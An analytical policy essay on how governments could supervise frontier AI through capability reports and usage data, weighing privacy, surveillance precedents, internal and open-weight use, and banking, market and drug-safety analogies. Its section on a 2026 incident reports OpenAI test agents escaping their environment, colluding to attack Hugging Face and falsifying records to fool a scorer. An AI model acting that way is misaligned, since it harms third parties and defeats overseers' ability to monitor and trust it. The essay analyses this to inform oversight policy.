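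But national governments have been slow to give up bulk retention. In 2021, France's highest administrative court largely preserved the French system by relying on the national security exception. An exception meant for emergencies can last for years if a government keeps declaring the same threat.

### New uses and political targets

When a government collects data for a popular purpose, others often want to use it too. Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace covid-19 contacts. In January 2021, it acknowledged that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, but by then people had already installed the app, relying on the earlier promise.

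Police use of Google's location records followed a similar course without any change in the law, as each success encouraged further requests. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first warrant for data on all phones in an area in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The danger to political critics is greater with chatbots because people use them to prepare things they haven't yet said in public. An official with access to the logs could read a journalist's draft questions or an opposition party's plans for a protest. Nicholas also points out that a chat log seldom shows the context. A request to write an email about an unpaid bill might come from a fraudster or from someone who feels awkward about asking a friend for money, and a hostile official could assume it was fraud.

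American surveillance law shows how a purpose limit can fail. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants. FBI staff may search these communications for foreign intelligence or evidence of crime. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd.

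The FBI then required staff to justify their searches and get approval for sensitive ones. Reported searches for information about Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 57,000 in 2023. The drop exaggerates the improvement, because nearly 2 million of the 2021 searches came from one hacking investigation. It still suggests that approval rules can work when staff must follow them before seeing any data. The special court that oversees the programme found the abuses, but only after they had happened.

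A warrant for each search would be a stronger protection because a judge outside the agency would have to agree first. But police may still be able to use what they find under a defective warrant if they relied on it in good faith. NC Criminal Law predicts that Chatrie will probably stay convicted for this reason, even though he won his case in the Supreme Court.

An outside watchdog can lose its ability to operate if its members are dismissed. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes such as Section 702. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs for much of its work. A law that relies on a watchdog should therefore protect its members from dismissal and let a court step in if the posts are empty.

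### Theft and leaks

Hackers steal data from governments too. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances, families and foreign contacts. American officials blamed China. A central store of AI conversations would be at least as attractive to spies as those records. Nicholas also warns that competitors could use a model's leaked answers to copy it cheaply.

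The most reliable protection is not to have the data. In July 2025, Google moved its users' location histories from its servers to their phones, and it says it can no longer answer police demands for data on everyone in an area. The change would also keep the histories from a thief who broke into Google's servers, but it deprives police of evidence in cases like the bank robbery. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

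Deletion rules are weaker than they look because a court can suspend them. For several months in 2025, a court order in the copyright case required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. A statute that requires a supervisor to delete records after 90 days should therefore specify what happens to those records when someone sues.

Capability reports contain fewer personal details than usage data, but some could help an attacker directly. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Other hackers built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A secret report on a model's ability to break into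 hospital computers could cause similar damage if it described the method and leaked before the hospitals fixed the flaw.

Even a regulator created to improve security can be a weak point. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept companies' reports on the vulnerabilities of chemical plants. CISA said the data was encrypted and found no evidence that the hackers had copied any of it, but warned that they might have had access to the reports.

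A supervisor rarely needs to keep the most dangerous details in its own files. It could receive the result, the test conditions and a summary of the method, and send inspectors to read the rest on the developer's premises. Illinois already lets developers require this arrangement for auditors. The arrangement makes theft harder but slows analysis, and inspectors would have to trust the developer not to change the files between visits.

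### Self-censorship

People may also change what they ask if they think officials are watching. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that a lack of privacy protections would discourage people from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used 32 months of data to compare traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the Snowden revelations. Views had been rising, but they dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method, and then kept falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop. However, the Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months before the revelations, and interest in terrorism might have declined anyway as the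 news faded.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Marthews and Tucker, used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Independent raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or to embarrass them personally. After June 2013, people searched less for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for terms that seemed personally embarrassing. The falls were much smaller than those on Wikipedia, but because the study compared terms on many subjects, a fading news story is a less likely explanation.

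An experiment can test the cause more directly. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Stoycheff showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to speak up when they thought others disagreed with them. But the sample was small, and participants only said what they would do.

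These studies all deal with secret or sweeping surveillance, and none concerns chatbots, so we can't infer from them how people would react to a monthly table that identifies nobody. But they are a reason to expect that access to individual conversations would discourage some lawful questions, especially about subjects that look suspicious out of context. For example, a novelist researching a bombing or a parent whose son has joined an extremist group might decide not to ask.

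Self-censorship would also distort the statistics. Suppose the number of people who want advice about an abusive partner rises by 25%, while fear of monitoring keeps 20% of them from asking. The number of requests would not change, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so a ministry would see no sign that the problem was growing. Clear limits on collection might reduce the effect, but people would have to know about them and believe them, and the studies didn't test whether they would.

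### A supervisor with other interests

A government can be a developer's customer and opponent as well as its supervisor. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries.

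Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures and found them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic also needed the same administration's goodwill to release its newest models. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Amazon warned in June of a way around a model's safeguards, and the warning eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. The government and the industry had not agreed on how serious such a weakness must be to justify action. A source told Axios that a common standard might have prevented the controls. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and also sells its own.

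A serious weakness could have justified the export controls on its own, and the Axios report does not show that they were a punishment for the earlier dispute. But without published criteria, outsiders had little way to tell whether they were. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of openness and an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. A developer has one more reason to test less rigorously if it expects officials to use a bad result against it in an unrelated dispute.

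Access to usage records would make the possible misuse even more serious. The contract dispute was partly about whether the military could use Claude for surveillance. A government that already held Claude's conversations could analyse them with another company's model, without Anthropic's agreement.

The obvious safeguard is to keep the supervisor separate from the agencies that buy or use AI. The voluntary federal reviews are poorly separated, because the official who decides which models they cover heads the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. The civilian alternative, CAISI, is short of money. Axios reports that its budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan.

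A second safeguard is a scale of severity, published before anyone knows which company it will affect, with a right to challenge decisions in court. Judges can act quickly, as in Anthropic's case, where the first ruling came about a month after the designation. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers. People often never find out that officials have read their conversations, so they cannot sue unless the law requires someone to tell them.

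## How can supervisors see use inside companies and of open-weight models?

A supervisor who could read every customer's conversations would still miss two kinds of use. AI companies run models for their own research, often before customers can use them, and people outside those companies run open-weight models on machines that send no records to anyone.

### Use before release

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that developers often use new models for AI research before releasing them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that these internal models will usually be more capable than public ones, and note that staff may run them with fewer safeguards.

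The state laws and the EU's code tie their main reports on a model to its release. A company that used a model internally for six months before selling it could publish its report in the sixth month. If it never sold the model, it would not have to publish the report.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law sets no minimum for the assessment, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty without a minimum gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them badly.

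They also object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing these summaries. If an Illinois agency learned that a company's unreleased model had started deceiving its operators, the federal government would probably be better placed to respond but might never receive the report.

### The Hugging Face attack

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some agents got out of the test environment, and by July 11 hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a public platform where people share open-weight models and datasets. The public learned about the incident in stages.

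| Date | Who disclosed it | What people learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The attackers were its own agents, some of them running on an unreleased model |
| Early August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and had also compromised OpenAI's own systems |
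| August 26 | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and what they were trying to achieve |

The victim raised the alarm, and OpenAI took another five days to say publicly that its models were responsible. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers, nobody outside the company could have noticed. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the public, and possibly some policymakers, still knew remarkably little about the event.

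Only California's law, of the three state laws, was in force at the time, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that it arguably required no report. Nobody was hurt, so the attack could be reportable only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption probably did not apply. Still, it was unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and the link to a greater risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires, was even harder to establish.

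The investigators later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which strengthened the case for deception. In the reasoning the investigators read, however, the falsification was meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. This evidence became public about six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, while California's deadline for a report is 15 days. A company may therefore need a full investigation to find out whether it had to report the incident to the state.

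The EU requirement to report serious cybersecurity breaches may not have applied either, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The European Commission also had no enforcement powers until August 2.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or expose a security failure. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice while it is still containing the problem and a fuller account afterwards.

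### What the logs showed

After OpenAI's announcement, a coalition asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. OpenAI meanwhile agreed to a private one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company's offices. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

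Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and then recruited others. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical, but joined anyway.

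The logs also led to a corrected explanation of the agents' motive. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, believed that the agents had broken in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. To prevent a repeat, a company can protect an answer key by moving it, but if hundreds of agents cooperate to deceive a scorer, the company has to look at how it trains and monitors them.

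However, internal logs are not fully reliable evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A supervisor should therefore require developers to keep a second record that the agents can't access.

Many transcripts were also far too long for a person to read in the time available, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. A government office would also need AI to read so much text, and it would do better to use another developer's model.

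OpenAI planned for a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts. It later invited the investigators back twice and provided a second, overlapping set of some 1,200 transcripts, which led them to revise their report significantly. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. An inspector who had received only the first set would have had much weaker evidence for any conclusion.

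OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreement did not cover its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the earlier incidents in training or its plans to prevent another attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a wider inquiry, which would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the investigation, called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and for a law to compel it after serious incidents. That is a sensible model for a supervisor, because OpenAI was free to refuse any question.

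### A duty to report on automated research

Incident reports start after something has gone wrong. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to regularly disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The reasoning is that a company whose AI does much of its research could improve its models faster than regulators can revise their rules.

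Americans for Responsible Innovation had described such a duty in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government, with figures that an auditor could check and a description of how people oversee the automated work. They would have four business days to report any important change between reports. The government could order an examination where it had cause for concern, and would publish combined findings once a year.

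The duty would apply to a company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the reports concern a company's research as a whole, a company with one model above the threshold should also have to report work done with smaller models. The blueprint also counts internal use as deployment, so its safety standards would apply before a model is released.

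The proposal's main weakness is that the blueprint leaves crucial terms undefined. A "material change" could be a new model that doubles the speed of research, or the removal of a human check. Without examples of both, companies would either report too little or send notices about everything.

### What the figures look like

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, suggests what a quarterly report might contain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed staff-assigned research tasks without anyone stepping in.

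| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, because most researchers had several running at once.

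These figures show clearly that OpenAI was handing much more work to its agents, but they are weaker evidence that the agents had improved. The company acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If staff had given them only these two kinds of task, and monitoring had made up 20% of the total in March, the overall success rate would have been 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 36%. If monitoring then rose to half of the total, the same agents would have a success rate of 52%. A supervisor should therefore ask for success rates by type of task, and for results on a fixed set of tasks that the company repeats each quarter.

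Spending has a similar limitation, because a company can pay for an agent to run all night and get nothing useful. It is still a good early sign of change. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates recent growth in use from OpenAI's data. At that rate, use would grow about eightfold between quarterly reports, which is a good argument for the four-day notices.

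Companies also measure different things. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index behind the figure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Comparing 26% with 46% therefore doesn't show which company has automated more of its research.

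Neither figure measures how much faster AI itself is improving. METR came closer in its November study of Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The study was not a controlled experiment, and research with less clearly defined goals may not have sped up as much.

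### Fewer private lives, more trade secrets

Internal logs pose much less risk to the public's privacy than customer records, because an agent testing a training program has no reason to discuss anyone's illness or divorce. But companies also use AI to analyse customers' conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio, and a developer would have to keep those logs separate. Employees' privacy is also at stake, because a full record would show what each researcher tried and perhaps who had complained to a colleague about safety.

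The commercial risk is much greater. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data-processing system, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A supervisor would mainly be interested in the last step, which shows that a person still made the decision, while a competitor would be interested in all the earlier steps. That is why Anthropic redacted METR's November study so heavily. OpenAI likewise withheld some details of how it trained the unreleased model in the Hugging Face case.

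A government could get much of what it needs from summary statistics, such as the share of code changes that no person reviewed or the number of times a monitoring system stopped an agent. For the rest, inspectors could read transcripts at the company's offices, as Wijk and colleagues did.

There is less agreement about what the public should see. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that companies don't have to disclose most information about automated research, and generally favours publishing it, except for particularly sensitive material. OpenAI has also called for mandatory public disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Publishing broad figures while keeping methods confidential would satisfy most people on both sides. OpenAI's November figures suggest that a company can disclose a good deal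 about automation without revealing how it trains its models.

### Open-weight models

A government at least knows which company has the logs of internal use. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be thousands of separate logs or none, and the developer can't close an account or repair a filter on a copy someone has already downloaded.

How much this matters depends partly on how capable open-weight models are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

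The two estimates measure different abilities. Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models across many subjects, whereas Epoch AI looked only at hacking. A model can have a high average score across many tests and still be poor at a long attack, where one mistake can ruin many later steps. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, so part of the difference may come from which models were available on each date.

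A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. On AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went straight from always failing to always succeeding. An open-weight model only slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra might likewise fail for months and then succeed nearly every time after one update.

The lag does make capability reports on closed models more useful. If the cybersecurity gap stays at six or seven months, a downloadable model could by about mid-2027 match what GPT-6.2 Astra did in November 2026. Hospitals and water companies could treat that date as a rough deadline for improving their defences, though the gap could easily shrink.

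### What a supervisor can still find out

A government can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. It should test the model without safeguards, because users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests. It should also try retraining the model to do dangerous tasks, as a capable criminal might. The weights of a particular release don't change, so the government can repeat the tests whenever better tools appear.

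Cloud companies can give supervisors some data on use. A service that runs open-weight models for its customers can count their requests. A company that only rents out machines may know only who the customer is and how much computing power they used. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since a downloaded copy might serve a million people or never be run.

Surveys can reach organisations that use their own hardware, though criminals are unlikely to respond. Suppose a national survey suggests that 50,000 businesses use open-weight models, and cloud companies report 35,000 business customers for them. Assuming both figures are accurate, at least 15,000 businesses would be running the models somewhere else. The number could be higher, because some businesses use both a cloud service and their own machines.

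That leaves incident reports from victims, which don't depend on who ran the model. Hugging Face detected an attack by an AI agent without help from OpenAI, but OpenAI then identified the models and had the transcripts. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on a home computer, the investigation might have stopped at Hugging Face's announcement unless police found the computer.

### Customers whose records the provider does not keep

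Use of closed models is almost as hard to examine when customers have zero-retention contracts. The provider doesn't keep the conversations, so a supervisor can't later ask it to sort them in a new way, check whether a filter made a mistake or reconstruct an attack spread over many requests.

A supervisor could still require the provider to keep counts of requests and safety alerts. Otherwise the missing customers could distort the national figures. Suppose a provider keeps logs for customers who make 60% of its requests, and 10 per million of those requests are hacking attempts. If the rate among the other customers is 2 per million, the overall rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8 per million. If the other customers' rate is 30 per million, perhaps because criminals have stolen some of their accounts, the overall rate is 18 per million. Whoever publishes a rate should therefore also state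 what share of requests it leaves out.

To investigate a serious incident, the supervisor would have to ask the customer, which may have kept its own logs. A law could require businesses to store logs of their riskiest uses on their own servers for a limited time. These uses might include agents with access to power stations' control systems. That would preserve evidence without creating a central store of conversations, but a dishonest customer could delete its logs before anyone asked for them.

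## How could supervisors combine the two kinds of information?

Capability reports and usage data are most useful when supervisors use each to decide what to request from the other. If a developer reports that a new model can break into well-defended networks, the supervisor can start counting user requests for help with such attacks. If many of those requests mention one brand of hospital software, testers can include it in the next simulated network. To estimate how many attacks succeed, a supervisor can combine a rough count of attempts from usage statistics with rough estimates from tests of how often the later steps succeed.

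A fixed reporting form can't include follow-up questions about a connection like this, because whoever wrote the form didn't know about the hospital software. An official has to notice the connection and have the power to ask about it.

### The case for a standing supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee AI developers much as they oversee banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at any level and examine new products before launch without opening a formal investigation. They can also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to imposing a penalty. For AI, Wills suggests a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Officials would start with regular reports and ask for more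 information if something worried them. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

He mainly argues that nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write, because AI changes quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Rules written today could miss the real danger and obstruct harmless work. Supervisors can learn first and tighten their demands later. They can also find out about new abilities a developer has not announced, and give hospitals or power companies time to prepare before a release.

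In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. It is hard to show that nothing else would work for AI, because the first state reporting law has been in force for less than a year. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for his view, though, since that law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report it.

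A more ambitious version adds constant contact and a permanent team for each company. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisory staff spend most of their time reading figures that large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and occasionally study one subject in depth. They mostly check whether the bank manages its own risks well, and examine the underlying data when an answer looks wrong. An AI supervisor could likewise start by reviewing a developer's testing procedures and repeat a test itself if the result was surprising.

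Constant contact suits AI because a model can cause harm during internal use, before any inspection timed for its launch. Permanent teams also make reports harder to game. A developer that knows officials look only at one jailbreak score can train its model to resist those particular jailbreaks, but it can't prepare as easily for unexpected questions from someone who knows its systems well.

The team could work mostly from its own offices, as British bank supervisors do, and visit the company when it needs to examine a model's weights, which are too valuable to copy. US nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants because they need to look at pumps and valves.

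### Capture, evasion and slow decisions

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, is a bigger danger with supervision than with fixed rules. Supervisors have more discretion, and they work largely in secret because companies share more when they expect confidentiality. AI companies can also offer supervisors much higher salaries than governments do. Even an honest official who spends years among a company's engineers may start to see problems as the engineers do.

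Wills proposes several remedies, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Each rotation loses some of the knowledge that justified a permanent team. Five years also seems too long for AI, because a supervisor would see many generations of models in that time. Comparing companies loses less knowledge, and an official who has read three developers' tests for the same danger will notice if a fourth developer's test is unusually easy.

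Companies can also hide things from supervisors. Staff can agree things in unrecorded conversations, and the company selects and organises most of what supervisors read. Supporters of supervision reply that a company caught hiding something can expect a much more intrusive examination, and that evasion is even easier under every other kind of regulation. This is a good reason to prefer supervision to a form that companies fill in every quarter, but it doesn't show that supervisors would find out enough. Although OpenAI was cooperating, investigators of the Hugging Face attack revised their report significantly after the company gave them more transcripts.

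Information is also of little use if officials are slow to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. An AI law could require a supervisor to set a deadline for resolving every serious warning and to explain in writing why it let any deadline pass.

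### Banks: reports on the company and on its customers

Bank supervisors in the United States have long used both kinds of information. Every quarter, banks file standard reports on their loans, deposits and losses, which examiners check. These reports describe the bank, as a capability report describes a model. Banks must also report on some customers, filing a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash and a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering, fraud or another crime.

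In the 2023 financial year, the US Treasury's financial crimes office received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports. The evidence on their usefulness is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, asked 19 of them about their monitoring in 2017. Their software produced about 16 million alerts that year, from which staff filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held at every bank, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

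Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found in 2020 that more than 72% had used reports from banks in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is compatible with the 4% figure, which understates the benefit because an agent can search the database years later and find a useful report without ever contacting the bank. But a large majority of agents could use the database even if most of its reports were worthless. The banks' trade group also had an interest in showing that the work was wasteful, and the agents had an interest in keeping their access.

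An AI reporting duty modelled on these rules would probably work less well. Chatbot companies, unlike banks, often don't know who their customers are. A payment has an amount, a date and a recipient, and often leaves a record at two banks, so software can compare it with other payments fairly easily. Software that scans conversations has to infer what someone meant, and most of the people it flagged would be harmless because dangerous users are so rare. A report about a conversation would also do more harm to an innocent person than a report about a cash deposit.

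The relation between the two systems is more useful to copy than the reports themselves. Bank examiners check whether a bank's monitoring software covers the right transactions and whether staff deal with the alerts, rather than reading millions of payments themselves. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, shows why these checks are needed. For more than six years, its software left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. A government that counted only suspicious activity reports would not have known how much the bank had failed to examine.

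### Stock markets: one record of every order

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, partly because they had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options.

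With a complete record, supervisors can answer some questions that no company could answer alone. When shares in the video-game retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff could count how many accounts traded them each day. The number rose from under 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on January 27. Nobody can yet make a similar count of attackers who use several companies' AI models.

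The audit trail has been expensive and controversial. By the mid-2020s it cost roughly $250 million a year to run. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan, which had let the exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. Investors also sued, arguing that the government was searching their records without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

In March 2020, the SEC dropped the plan to collect Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025, it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals. The database still gives each customer a coded identifier that is the same at every broker. If someone buys shares through three brokers the day before a takeover, an investigator can see that one person made all three purchases and then ask a broker for the name.

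AI companies could use a similar code for accounts they have banned for serious misuse, perhaps derived from a payment card. A supervisor could then learn that the same card had paid for banned accounts at three companies, without receiving the card number. But the code would be less reliable than one based on a Social Security number, because criminals can use stolen cards or run many accounts. If the code covered all users, officials could piece together one person's activity across every chatbot, so it should cover only banned accounts and expire after a fixed time.

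The central database itself is a poor template for AI supervision. A conversation about a divorce reveals much more than an order to buy 100 shares, and even the share records led to years of litigation.

### Medicines: asking questions of data that stays put

Medicines regulators know that tests before approval miss rare harms. If a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, much as incident reports do for AI. These reports can show that a problem may exist, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

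In 2007, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system that could search the health data of at least 100 million people. In the resulting system, called Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own patient records in a common format rather than sending them to a central store. The FDA's coordinating centre sends them a program, they run it on their own computers, and they normally send back only summary results.

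After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. An early pilot of the system compared new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older blood thinner, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors were probably reporting bleeding more often because the drug was new. A count of AI incidents could mislead in the same way after a famous attack, as companies start to look harder for incidents and victims become more willing to report them.

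The pilot's quick answer was incomplete because it did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014, the FDA published a more careful study of over 134,000 older patients. In that study, dabigatran was associated with fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. A supervisor that can send a query within days should therefore treat the first result as provisional and as a reason to do a better study.

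Sentinel is the best of the three models for usage data, but AI differs from medicine in several ways. Hospitals and insurers already use standard codes for diagnoses and prescriptions, whereas AI companies have no common code for an attempted break-in. Attackers also disguise their requests, which patients rarely do with their illnesses. Health records show what happened after the patient took the drug, while a chatbot's log usually ends before any harm. Most importantly, the organisations holding Sentinel's data didn't make the drug, so an insurer has little reason to hide a side effect. An AI developer answering a query about its own model may have a strong reason to hide problems, so a supervisor would have to check that the developer ran the query honestly on complete data.

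### Auditing the company's own monitoring

Supervisors could test the company's monitoring directly. Suppose their staff secretly make 200 simulated attempts at misuse through ordinary accounts, and the company's software catches 180. Its estimated detection rate is then 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the company reported 450 attempts that quarter, the true number was probably about 500, ignoring false alarms. If it reports 475 the next quarter, but a new test finds that the detection rate has risen to 95%, the estimate is still 500. Without the new test, an official would have wrongly concluded from the reports that misuse had risen by 6%.

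The artificial attempts would have to resemble real ones, and criminals may use methods the testers have not thought of. Still, these tests make usage statistics much easier to interpret, and officials don't have to read any customer conversations.

The largest effort in the United States to have outsiders check AI companies' controls is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates in December that the companies agreed on.

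| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
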